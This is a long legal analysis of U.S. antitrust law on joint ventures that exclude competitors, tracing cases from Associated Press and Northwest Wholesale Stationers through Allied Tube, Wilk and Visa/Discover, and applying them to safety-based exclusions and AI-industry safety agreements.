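Judges can supervise such a decree more easily because they do not have to set a price, but members can also evade it more easily by voting against a competitor and giving some other reason. Hand acknowledged that members might ignore the new rule, but he would not assume they would, and he thought the court could go no further.

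### Narrow and broad readings

On a broad reading, competitors that gain an important advantage by pooling their resources must share it with every other competitor on equal terms. Black's refusal to require indispensability supports this reading, as does his statement that the decree required AP to furnish news to members' competitors "without discrimination". Hand even called AP, at one point, a combination "bound to admit all on equal terms".

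On a narrow reading, members of such a venture may not reject an applicant, or make joining harder for it, on the grounds that it competes with one of them. They may still limit membership for other reasons.

The text supports the narrow reading. The decree expressly allowed AP to restrict admission, Black denied that he was treating AP as a public utility, and Douglas said that AP did not have to serve everyone. When Black wrote "without discrimination", he was interpreting a decree that protected members' competitors from being treated worse than other applicants. The Supreme Court similarly described the remedy in 2004 as "nondiscriminatory admission to the club".

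The narrow reading still goes beyond the St. Louis case in one respect, because it applies even when rivals can do without the venture's product. But since 1985 the Court has not presumed an exclusion unlawful unless the venture has market power or exclusive access to something that rivals need to compete effectively.

A neutral rule can also have the same result as an open ban on competitors. If AP had admitted only newspapers at least twenty years old, it would have kept out nearly every newcomer that threatened a member. The decree covered rules with a similar "purpose or effect", so neutral wording alone would not have made the age rule permissible.

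AP's discrimination was easy to see because applicants that didn't compete with any member got in free. In a safety research venture run by AI developers, almost every applicant might compete with the members, leaving no favored group to compare them with. A court would then have to look more closely at the reason for a membership rule and at whether existing members met the same standard.

### The Trusted News Initiative lawsuit

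AP is a defendant in a more recent case in which the government has relied on the 1945 decision. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, and several other online publishers sued AP, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and Reuters in 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets*, they accused the news organizations of a group boycott. They say the defendants used the Trusted News Initiative, a partnership with companies including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, to get the large internet platforms to remove rival publishers that had contradicted the defendants' reporting on Covid-19 and U.S. politics.

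The defendants say that they only shared information about harmful disinformation, and that each platform decided for itself what to remove. They also argue that antitrust law does not cover a loss of competition in the "marketplace of ideas".

The U.S. Department of Justice disputed this last argument in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, filed on July 11, 2025. The department took no position on the facts or on whether the court should dismiss the case. It cited *Associated Press* to show that news organizations must obey the same antitrust law as other businesses, and that an association's rules for its members are agreements under Section 1. It also used that decision as an example of rules so restrictive that a court can condemn them without an elaborate study of the market. It quoted Black and Hand on the value of diverse sources, and argued that an agreement that reduces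 the variety of viewpoints can harm competition where readers want that variety.

The 1945 opinions clearly support the department's points about news organizations and association rules, but they give less support to its argument about viewpoints. Black praised diverse sources to reject AP's First Amendment defense, not to define the harm a plaintiff must prove. Hand did count the readers' loss as a harm, so his opinion supports the viewpoint argument better than Black's does.

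The rule about admission does not decide this lawsuit, because the publishers complain that they lost access to the platforms, not that the Trusted News Initiative refused to admit them. The defendants also deny that they agreed with the platforms to exclude anyone, so the publishers have to prove that they did. The government did not have this problem in 1945, because AP's restrictions were written into its by-laws and AP admitted that they existed.

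## Northwest Wholesale Stationers, 1985: when exclusion is presumed unlawful

For forty years after the AP decision, a firm that competitors had shut out could hope to win without proving that the exclusion had hurt competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court made that much harder by limiting the cases in which courts may presume harm. The Court also rejected the idea, which came from a case about a Texas securities dealer, that an exclusion is unlawful merely because the group gave no reasons and held no hearing.

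### The dealer who lost his telephone lines

In 1958 Harold Silver of Dallas arranged private telephone lines to the trading desks of ten firms that belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. His two firms were not members. They traded securities over the counter (directly with other dealers), so they depended on hearing the latest offers immediately.

The exchange's rules required members to get its approval for such lines. It approved most of them temporarily, but in February 1959 it ordered the members to disconnect them, without warning Silver. He telephoned, wrote and traveled to New York to find out why, but officials told him the exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to Silver, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

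In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exchange and its members had violated Section 1. They had jointly withheld a service that Silver needed to compete effectively, which would normally be a boycott and unlawful per se, even though the members were still willing to trade with him.

The exchange did have a possible excuse in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required exchanges to police their members' conduct, including dealings with unreliable outsiders. The Court was willing to excuse restraints of trade that were necessary for this policing. But refusing to tell Silver what he was accused of, or to let him answer, did nothing to protect investors, so the Act did not excuse it. The exchange disclosed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, but the Court declined to consider whether they were good enough.

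### An expulsion from a buying cooperative

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock. Pacific Stationery joined in 1958 and sold supplies both to consumers and to other retailers. In 1974 the cooperative adopted a by-law that banned members from doing both, but exempted Pacific. Three years later, Pacific's controlling owners changed, and the new owners did not officially inform the cooperative's directors, apparently in breach of another by-law. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without giving it an explanation, notice or a hearing.

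Northwest later said it had expelled Pacific for failing to report the change of ownership. Pacific said the members already knew about the change and were punishing it for its wholesale business.

Pacific could still buy from Northwest at the same price as members, but it lost the year-end rebate, which divided the cooperative's profits among members in proportion to their purchases. Pacific's last rebate was about $10,000, in a year when its sales were about $7.6 million. The appeals court thought Pacific had also lost the use of Northwest's warehouse and fast order service, but the Supreme Court found no support for this in the record.

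The trial court ruled for Northwest because Pacific had shown possible damage to itself but not to competition. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Relying on *Silver*, it held that the expulsion was unlawful per se because Northwest had provided no procedure for challenging it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, with two justices not taking part.

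### When a court may presume harm

The Court identified features that its earlier boycott cases, including *Associated Press* and *Silver*, tended to share. The boycotting firms had often cut the victim off from a supply, facility or market that it needed to compete. They frequently dominated their market and generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. An exclusion could be unlawful per se without having all these features.

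A buying cooperative is very different from such a boycott. It helps small shops cut their prices and keep goods in stock, so they can compete better with large ones. It also needs rules, such as making members disclose who owns them, which may help it judge whether they can pay their bills. The Court therefore required a plaintiff in Pacific's position to show that the cooperative had "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Pacific had not tried to show either, because it had relied on the lack of a hearing. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial court's decision under the rule of reason.

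Either condition can be enough to pass this threshold. A small group of manufacturers could meet the second if it owned the only laboratory able to run a test that every product had to pass. But the Court did not say that meeting a condition always makes an exclusion unlawful per se. It also considered whether the earlier boycotts had a plausible business justification, so a powerful venture with a good justification for the exclusion can still argue that the rule of reason should apply.

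Members of a venture can still face antitrust liability if they let an outsider use it. The Court noted that Northwest still dealt with Pacific, though not on equal terms, and said that even this might be unlawful per se if it put a competitor at a severe disadvantage. Losing a rebate worth little more than 0.1% of sales hardly seems severe, but an outsider that had to pay twice the members' price for an important service might have a better case.

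### What remains of the right to a hearing

The Court said that the antitrust laws "do not themselves impose on joint ventures a requirement of process", so whether an exclusion is lawful does not depend on whether the excluded firm received a hearing. The stock exchange had needed a hearing only because it relied on the Securities Exchange Act to excuse conduct that was otherwise unlawful. Northwest had no comparable law to rely on. The appeals court had cited a statute that lets cooperatives pay rebates to their members, but the Supreme Court found that it gave them no general authority to regulate their industry.

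Procedure can still matter as evidence. The Court said that Pacific's claim that the expulsion was retaliation might be "more troubling". It added that a court applying the rule of reason could infer an anticompetitive motive if the expulsion had little to do with making the cooperative work better. Members who gave no reason at the time will find it harder to convince a judge that the reason they offer in court is the real one.

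### Which membership rules are reasonably necessary

Five years before *Northwest Wholesale*, a federal appeals court explained in more detail how to judge a membership rule when the venture is powerful but the per se rule does not apply. In *United States v. Realty Multi-List, Inc.*, Judge Goldberg (1980) examined the admission rules of a multiple listing service, through which real estate brokers share information about their homes for sale.

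Eight brokers founded the service in Columbus, Georgia, in 1967. By 1976 it had more than 45 member firms and over $50 million in annual sales, and it was the only such service in the county. One broker testified that his firm's sales doubled in the year after he joined. Members could not show outsiders the book of listings, although an outsider could work with the broker in charge of a home.

Goldberg described this as a group boycott but refused to condemn it per se. Sharing listings gave buyers more choice and sellers a wider market. The members also needed some assurance about one another, because a broker could be responsible for another member's false statements to a buyer.

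The first step was to find out how much power the service had. It did not have to be a monopoly. It was enough if brokers could no longer compete effectively without it, which a court could judge from the number of brokers who used it, the value of the homes they sold through it, their success in selling them, and the presence or absence of rival services. If it had that much power, each membership rule had to serve a legitimate competitive need and be reasonably necessary and narrowly tailored to that need. Three rules failed:

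- Applicants needed a "favorable credit report and business reputation". Georgia already licensed brokers and investigated complaints, so the service had to show that it needed more protection than the state provided, or that the state did not enforce its own rules. The standard was also too vague. It could exclude a broker who paid bills slowly but had never defaulted, and one director testified that every man had to let his conscience define it.
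- Applicants needed an office that was open during customary business hours. This could exclude part-time brokers, who might suit clients with daytime jobs. If the service worried that members would be hard to reach, it could regulate that directly.
- Applicants had to buy a share at a price set by the directors, which had risen from $200 to as much as $3,000 before the service cut it to $1,000. Goldberg accepted a fee that covered the cost of setting up a new member and a proportionate part of the cost of maintaining and developing the service, including reasonable reserves. But directors who could charge any price could use it to keep newcomers out.

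The service had turned away only one person under these rules, but Goldberg considered this irrelevant because the rules let it exclude brokers without a good reason. His conclusion was conditional, because he left the trial court to decide whether the service had enough market power and whether its business affected interstate commerce enough for the Sherman Act to apply.

A court today might demand more evidence of harm than Goldberg did, because under *American Express* the plaintiff has to prove harm first. His standard for justifications, reasonable necessity, has held up better. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice said they would apply the rule of reason even to a normally forbidden type of agreement if it was reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits of a genuine collaboration.

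### Recent lawsuits over home listings

Several newer cases concern rules of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), a trade association whose members control most U.S. listing services. In *PLS.com v. Nat'l Ass'n of Realtors*, Judge Smith (2022) considered a complaint by PLS, a database for sellers who did not want to share every detail of their homes. After PLS had attracted thousands of agents, NAR required members who marketed a home publicly to submit it to a NAR-affiliated listing service within one business day. Agents who listed a home on PLS therefore had to submit it to PLS's competitors as well.

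The trial court dismissed the suit because PLS had not alleged harm to people buying or selling homes. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that agents are also customers because they pay for listing services and use them in their work, so harm to them can be enough. It held that PLS had adequately alleged a group boycott and left the trial court to choose later between the per se rule and the rule of reason. In *Top Agent Network v. Nat'l Ass'n of Realtors* (2023), the Ninth Circuit revived a similar suit by another private listing service. Both decisions concerned only what the plaintiffs had alleged, so neither established that NAR had broken the law.

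Real Estate Exchange (REX) got further in its lawsuit but lost. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States of America as Amicus Curiae* (2024) describes REX as a low-cost broker that avoided listing services because NAR's rules would have required it to offer commissions to buyers' brokers. It advertised homes on websites instead, mainly Zillow. In January 2021, Zillow began taking its listings directly from the listing services, which required it to join them. About 71 percent of NAR's affiliated services had adopted an optional NAR rule requiring members to display the services' listings separately from others. Zillow moved REX's homes to a second tab, "Other listings", which users had to click to see. Views of REX's listings fell by as much as 80 percent, and about 18 months later REX closed its residential brokerage.

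The Ninth Circuit ruled against REX in *Real Estate Exchange Inc v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025) because REX had not shown that NAR and Zillow had made an agreement. Each listing service had decided for itself whether to adopt NAR's rule, and 29 percent had not adopted it. The rule required separate displays but did not require Zillow to hide anyone's listings behind a second tab. The Department of Justice had taken no position on who should win, but had argued that an association's optional rules can still amount to an agreement among those who adopt them.

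REX told the Supreme Court in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that federal appeals courts disagreed about optional rules. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (Real Estate News, *Supreme Court declines REX-Zillow case, ending lengthy fight*, 2025), so the ruling stands, although it is not binding precedent.

REX lost partly because it had made NAR central to the alleged conspiracy, and the judges held that it had not properly raised a separate claim about Zillow and the individual listing services. That claim might have had a better chance, because members of those services had to follow the rule once their service adopted it. The case is of limited use for judging admission rules, since REX had chosen to stay outside the listing services.

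### The steps in a lawsuit today

Suppose the smoke-alarm makers that share a testing laboratory vote to reject a newcomer, and it sues them under Section 1. A court would go through roughly these steps, though not always in this order:

1. *Look for an agreement.* The vote is one, because the members are independent competitors. If the laboratory had only published an optional rule against testing outsiders' alarms, and each member had decided separately whether to follow it, the newcomer might have the same problem as REX.
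2. *Check the newcomer's injury.* The newcomer must have lost business because of something that also harms customers. Stores and builders that buy alarms count as customers, as well as households.
3. *Decide whether to presume harm.* The newcomer must show that the members have market power or exclusive access to something it needs to compete effectively. The members can still argue for the rule of reason if their membership rule plausibly helps the laboratory work better.
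4. *Under the rule of reason, require proof of harm to competition.* If alarms are just as cheap, plentiful and good without the newcomer, it loses here, as the company behind the Discover card did when it sued Visa.
5. *Examine the members' reason.* They might say that the newcomer could leak their unreleased designs. The court would be more skeptical if they had first mentioned this after the newcomer sued, or had admitted other firms with the same weakness.
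6. *Consider less restrictive alternatives.* The newcomer might propose sending in its alarms for testing without seeing anyone else's designs. If that would protect the members about as well, they will have difficulty defending the exclusion. If it would not, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefit of keeping the newcomer out.

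## Gas burners, engineers and chiropractors: safety as a reason to exclude

The smoke-alarm makers might also say they turned the newcomer away because its alarms are dangerous. Competitors have made similar arguments about gas burners, building design, electrical tubing and the treatment of back pain. Courts do not let competitors justify restraining trade by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. They are more receptive to the argument that a safety rule makes the members' joint product work, although the two arguments can be hard to separate.

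### The burner that could not get gas

Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. According to Whittemore's case summary, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas & Coke Co*, the tests covered safety, utility and durability. The association refused to approve the Radiant Burner.

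The company sued the association and ten of its members, which included pipeline companies, gas distributors and rival manufacturers. It alleged that the tests were not objective because some of its competitors influenced them, and that two distributors refused to supply gas for its burner because the burner had no seal. Without gas, homeowners could not use the burner even if they were willing to buy one without a seal.

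The trial court dismissed the complaint, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co.* (1961), relying on *Klor's*, the case of the boycotted appliance shop. The Court said the company had to allege only a violation of the law and resulting damage to itself, which is less than a plaintiff would need today. The ruling let the lawsuit go ahead without establishing that the tests were biased or that the burner was safe.

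The Court later cited the case to support the point that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than those who only agree on one. The association could have published its opinion of the burner and let customers decide, but the alleged refusal to supply gas took that decision away from them.

### The engineers who would not quote a price

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, of whom about 12,000 were consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. A client who wanted to compare prices had to choose one engineer, negotiate, and start again with another if the talks failed. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

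The federal government sued in 1972. The society replied that designing an economical structure takes more work than designing a wasteful one, so engineers who had to bid low would skimp on the design. It also argued that clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of ability, which would endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. The ban could work as claimed only by keeping prices up, so the defense confirmed that the ban suppressed competition. The Court called the defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

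The Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition, assuming that it improves quality and safety as well as price. Judges could not reopen that decision for one industry, even if the assumption was sometimes wrong. An exception for dangerous products would also leave little of the law intact, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if badly made. An industry that wanted different treatment had to ask Congress, which had already granted exemptions to agricultural cooperatives and insurers.

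Individual clients and engineers could still put safety first. A client could pay more for an engineer it trusted, and an engineer could decline to quote a price before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers without competitive bidding. But the society could not make that choice for every client.

The Court left some room for safety rules. It noted that lower courts had upheld restrictions on how a product was sold that had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's aim of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. The society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

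Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful but wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever defend an ethical rule by showing that it benefits something other than competition. Blackmun thought the engineers would lose either way because their ban was much too broad. It stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once, even if the client had given each complete information about the project.

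### The vote against plastic conduit

Conduit is the hollow tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all of it was steel in 1980, when a company called Indian Head began to sell a plastic version. Indian Head said its conduit was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that it might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

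Conduit sales depended heavily on the National Electrical Code, which a private group, the National Fire Protection Association, revised every three years. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law. Testing laboratories normally would not list a product that didn't meet it, and many insurers would not cover a building that didn't comply. One of the association's expert panels approved plastic conduit for the 1981 code, so the proposal needed only a majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting.

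Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership and attendance. Allied Tube's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits explained their opposition at the meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390, and the association's board let the result stand because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

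Indian Head sued, and the jury held Allied Tube liable even though it found that the company had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury decided that Allied Tube had subverted the association's process and harmed competition, and that it could have opposed plastic in a less restrictive way. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before tripling, for sales lost because its product was missing from the code.

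Allied Tube argued that it was immune because antitrust law generally does not punish companies for trying to influence the government, and many governments copied the code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, seven to two, because the association was not a legislature and Allied Tube had organized the vote itself instead of just trying to persuade an independent body. The Court did not review the jury's finding of liability, so the case is weaker authority on how much a sincere belief about safety should count.

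Justice Byron White, in dissent, objected that people who help write safety codes would now risk antitrust liability. The majority replied that its ruling covered only those with an economic interest who also took part in the decision. Companies could still lobby governments directly or present accurate scientific evidence to the association.

The Court also said that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with an interest in suppressing a product from biasing the result. Following the association's own rules is not enough if those rules lack such safeguards. A venture run entirely by competitors would have trouble meeting this standard if its members voted on whether a rival was safe.

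The association's later decisions suggest that the steel companies could have asked for less. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three stories in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987. The scientific concern was about high-rise fires, so a height limit in 1980 would have addressed much of it without excluding plastic conduit entirely.

### The doctors' boycott of chiropractors

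A federal appeals court was more sympathetic to a safety argument in a case about chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine. The American Medical Association (AMA) represented nearly half of the country's medical doctors. Principle 3 of its ethical code barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone who did not practice scientific healing.

In 1963 the AMA set up a Committee on Quackery, whose stated main mission was to contain and ultimately eliminate chiropractic. Three years later the AMA declared chiropractic an "unscientific cult", which brought chiropractors under Principle 3. The AMA then considered it unethical for a doctor to refer patients to a chiropractor, accept patients from one or teach at a chiropractic college. The organization that accredited hospitals warned that a hospital would "very probably" lose its accreditation if it let chiropractors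 use its facilities. Chiropractors who could not use hospital X-ray departments had to buy their own equipment.

In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, five chiropractors sued the AMA and several other medical organizations and lost before a jury. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge's instructions had let the jury accept a sincere fear of chiropractic as an excuse. The court (Doyle, 1983) distinguished doctors' concern for the public from their concern for their own patients.

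Even a "genuine and well-informed" concern for the general public was no defense to a boycott. States had licensed chiropractors, and private groups could not use economic pressure to override that decision. Doctors who considered chiropractic dangerous could try to persuade legislatures.

A concern for their own patients was different. Doyle thought that a doctor could clearly refuse to work with a chiropractor on a particular patient, and that two or three doctors treating the same patient could probably agree to refuse. The AMA had gone much further by adopting a national rule, so he allowed it a defense but made the defense hard to prove. If the chiropractors showed that the boycott had restricted competition, the AMA had to prove that:

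1. its doctors were genuinely concerned about using scientific method in the care of their own patients;
2. this concern was objectively reasonable;
3. it was the dominant motive for Principle 3 and for the AMA's efforts to carry it out;
4. nothing less restrictive of competition would have met the concern adequately.

The AMA lost the second trial, held without a jury, and Manion (1990) upheld the result in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*. The trial judge had accepted the first and third points, despite doubts about the AMA's sincerity and some evidence of economic motives. But the AMA had not shown that its concern was reasonable enough to justify boycotting a whole profession. The Committee on Quackery had seen evidence that chiropractic worked better than medicine for some problems, such as back injuries, and its members were not open-minded about it. The AMA also failed on the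 fourth point because it offered no evidence about milder measures, such as educating the public.

A court today might well reject the patient-care defense. Doyle relied partly on Blackmun's opinion in the engineers' case, which only one other justice had joined. Manion acknowledged that three later Supreme Court decisions might have undermined the defense, but he did not have to decide whether they had, because the AMA had lost under it anyway. The defense also depends on a doctor's personal responsibility for a patient, and a manufacturer or software company would have difficulty showing a similar responsibility.

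### Dangerous rivals and rules that make a venture work

These decisions suggest a distinction, although none states it in quite this form. Members of a venture can defend an exclusion by arguing that their membership rule makes the joint product work, or that it protects secrets they would otherwise be unwilling to share. A court can weigh these arguments because a better joint product benefits competition. Members cannot defend an exclusion by arguing that the public would be safer if a rival sold less, or that competition makes everyone careless.

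Suppose the newcomer's smoke alarms sometimes catch fire. If the members refuse to test them because households should not buy such alarms, they are making a decision that belongs to customers and legislators. Fear that a burning alarm could destroy the laboratory is a reason that concerns the venture itself, but a court would then ask whether the members could test the alarms in a fireproof room. The defect is the same in both cases, so the refusal should be judged by whom it protects and how closely it fits the danger.

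The distinction is less clear when the venture's product is a judgment about safety. A seal of approval is useless if every burner gets one, so rejecting unsafe burners both protects the public and keeps the seal useful. A helpful test is whether the members only publish their judgment or also cut off the firms that fail. But publication alone can shut a product out of the market if enough people rely on the judgment. In *Allied Tube*, the jury awarded damages for the code's own effect on the market, excluding any effect from governments adopting it as law.

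Members can also restate a safety concern as a benefit to competition. The AMA argued that patients cannot easily judge the quality of medical care, and that if doctors kept away from unscientific practitioners, patients would know they could trust doctors to use valid treatments. Manion found this argument "not unpersuasive in the abstract". The trial judge had rejected it because the AMA's expert had no studies or consumer surveys to support it. Another venture might succeed with better evidence that its rule gives customers information they need, but it would still have to explain why it could not publish that information instead.

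A more basic problem is that the 1978 decision relied on customers to choose the level of safety they want, which works best when the customer bears the risk. Drivers do not choose the engineer of a bridge they cross, and hotel guests do not choose the conduit in the walls, so a buyer may save money by exposing them to danger. The Court recognized that badly made products can harm the public, but it left that problem to Congress. This is less satisfactory when a technology is new and no legislature has dealt with its risks. Even so, the steel companies' conduct shows the danger of letting competitors address those risks instead, because they may sincerely fear a product that also threatens their profits.

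Judges are also poorly placed to settle the scientific question. Manion said the courts were not equipped to decide whether chiropractic was scientific, but the patient-care defense required them to decide whether the AMA's concern was reasonable. The trial judge did this partly by looking at how the committee had treated contrary evidence. A venture that consulted independent experts and recorded their reasons would be in a better position than one that asked its members' sales staff to vote.

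### Antitrust experts on AI safety agreements

Antitrust experts disagreed about a similar question in November 2026. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked them how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. One answer it offered was that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from agreements that merely restrain competition. The other was that firms need an exemption or official guidance, because such agreements are legally risky whatever their motive.

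Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One of them warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another respondent would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and saw a slippery slope without one.

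They also disagreed about whether safety benefits should count at all. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this answer invited agencies and courts to offset a loss of competition with safety benefits, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. On this view, if safety can justify less competition, other social and economic goals could too.

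The objection is persuasive when applied to an agreement to slow releases. AI firms that say a race to release new models makes them careless are making much the same argument as the engineers, and under the 1978 decision, proving it would not help them. The objection has less force against a venture that develops safety tests or fixes security flaws, because its members can defend a rule by showing that it improves the research. The Chamber did not ask whether such a venture could exclude a rival. One respondent thought it best for the government to regulate AI in advance, which is close to the Supreme Court's advice to the engineers to take their case to Congress.

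## Visa and Discover, 1994: when a venture may turn a rival away

The strongest authority for a venture that wants to keep a competitor out is *SCFC ILC, Inc. v. Visa USA, Inc* (1994). In 1988 Sears, the department-store company that owned the Discover card, tried to join Visa, and Visa changed its rules to prevent it. A jury found this unlawful, but the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and five other states, reversed the verdict. In 2003 another appeals court ruled against Visa over a different restriction, which stopped its members from issuing competitors' cards.

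### The by-law against Discover

Visa was a joint venture of about 6,000 financial institutions, mostly banks. It ran the network that carried each payment between the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank. The members issued the cards and set their own interest rates and fees, so they competed with one another for cardholders. Any institution eligible for federal deposit insurance could join, and the members included Citicorp, Ford and General Electric.

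Sears launched Discover in 1985 and ran it as both network and issuer. The card had no annual fee and paid cardholders cash back. By 1991 Sears had issued about 24 million cards, more than any Visa member.

When a Sears-owned bank applied to join Visa in 1988, Visa's board adopted By-law 2.06, which barred any applicant that issued Discover, American Express or other cards the board considered competitive. The board then rejected the bank.

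In 1990 Sears tried another way to join Visa, buying the assets of a bankrupt savings and loan association in Sandy, Utah, including its Visa membership. It prepared to launch a national Visa card called Prime Option, which would charge 9.9 percent interest for two months and 15.9 percent after that. Sears had ordered the first 1.5 million cards when Visa found out by accident, canceled the printing and invoked the by-law. Sears sued under Section 1.

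The jury sided with Sears. *Access Demands to Payment Systems Joint Ventures* (Balto, 1995) puts the potential triple damages at about $1 billion. Balto, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The trial judge openly disagreed with the verdict, reasoning that letting Sears in would harm competition more than keeping it out, because Visa and Mastercard would dominate the card business even more. But the judge let the verdict stand because the jury had heard enough evidence to reach a different conclusion.

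Visa wanted the judge to dismiss the case unless Sears could show that it needed Visa to compete. Sears conceded that it could not. The judge relied on *Associated Press* to hold that a competitive disadvantage could be enough.

### Forty-six percent or seventy-two

Visa cards had 45.6 percent of the market for general-purpose cards, Mastercard 26.4 percent, American Express 20.5 percent, Discover 5.5 percent and Diners Club 2 percent. Sears's expert, James Kearl, added Visa's and Mastercard's shares to get 72 percent, because Visa's members generally issued both cards. He concluded that the members had the ability and the incentive to keep prices up, and that adopting the by-law was itself an exercise of market power. Balto objected that the 72 percent did not measure what Sears had lost, because people with a Visa card could still get a Discover card.

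The Tenth Circuit relied on neither figure. Both sides had agreed that they competed as issuers, so the court compared individual issuers and put the largest, Citicorp, at 21.9 percent. The trial judge's figure was 11.4 percent, and the Tenth Circuit seems to have divided where it should have multiplied, but no issuer dominated on either number. The court also refused to treat rule-making as proof of market power, because no joint venture can work without rules. Sears had to show what the rule did, but it had no evidence that prices had risen or output had fallen.

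Comparing issuers one at a time is the weakest part of the decision. Sears was complaining about a rule the banks had adopted together, and thousands of banks with tiny shares can have considerable power if they all follow the same rule. The lack of evidence about prices was a more serious problem for Sears. Mastercard also rejected Prime Option, but in a November 1993 settlement it let its member NationsBank issue the card jointly with Discover's owner. Within about three months, before the card had appeared, competition from other low-rate cards had forced NationsBank to cut its interest rate. This suggests that cardholders had not lost much when Visa blocked the card a few years earlier.

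### Why the appeals court sided with Visa

The Tenth Circuit stressed that Sears was already competing vigorously. No evidence showed that Sears needed access to Visa to offer a cheap card, and it could have issued one under the Discover name. Sears had answered only that this would not suit its "branding strategy".

Sears's argument about future competitors was stronger. The president of Dean Witter, the Sears subsidiary responsible for Discover, testified that Sears would never have launched the card if it had known that this would disqualify it from Visa. Other companies might now decide against starting a network for the same reason, and nobody had started one since Visa adopted the by-law. The court dismissed this as speculation. The by-law may well have discouraged some newcomers, but there were other deterrents. Visa's chief executive later estimated that a new network would cost more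 than $1 billion, and it would have to attract both shops and cardholders when it had neither.

Visa justified the by-law mainly as protection against free-riding. It said Sears wanted to use a brand and operating systems that Sears had not helped create and had chosen to compete against. Sears called this a pretext, because Visa had already admitted thousands of latecomers that had taken none of the early risk, and because a payment network becomes more useful as it grows. Sears thought it naive to compare Visa to a small research laboratory forced to admit rival researchers. Under Sears's argument, a real research venture could still refuse latecomers.

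The court found no support for Sears's position in precedent or policy, but Balto noted that it never directly answered the point about open networks. The court treated the St. Louis terminals and the Associated Press as unusual cases. It also quoted a 1988 policy in which the Justice Department warned that compulsory admission would encourage free-riding on risky projects.

The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thought the court had accepted the free-riding argument far too easily. In *Exclusivity Rules in Network Joint Ventures*, he limits free riding to taking someone else's investment in a way that reduces the incentive to invest. Putting Visa's name on a Discover card without paying would qualify, but offering a Discover card alongside a Visa card is ordinary competition. Although Discover's owner had consulted Hovenkamp about the case, his criticism is fair, since it is hard to see why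 Sears would have been more of a free rider than Ford if both paid the same fees.

Visa also wanted to keep the networks separate. Its general counsel told Sears that admitting its bank would weaken competition between them. Witnesses added that Sears might get a seat on Visa's board, where it would see confidential plans. A successful issuer could get one, because Visa gave a seat to any member with more than 10 percent of Visa's card volume. A later trial court read the 1994 decision as resting on the concern about competition between networks, although the opinion relies more on free-riding.

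The Supreme Court declined to hear Sears's appeal in 1995.

### What happened when rivals got in

Balto collected several cases in which a lawsuit, or the threat of one, had opened a payment network to its competitors.

The earliest case involved Visa itself, which in 1971, under the name National BankAmericard, barred its members from issuing the card that became Mastercard. Worthen Bank of Arkansas sued, calling the rule a group boycott. An appeals court held that the rule of reason applied, and the parties settled. Visa then asked the Justice Department to approve a stricter rule. In 1975 the department declined, mainly because it did not know how the rule would affect the banks that process payments for shops. It was less worried about a limit on card-issuing banks. Visa tried to keep only that limit, found this impractical and gave up the rule entirely.

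Banks rushed to join both networks. Shops could now handle both cards through one bank, and many more began to accept cards. But the two networks soon had largely the same member banks, which gained little when one network took business from the other. Balto saw little competition between the networks over fees or technology.

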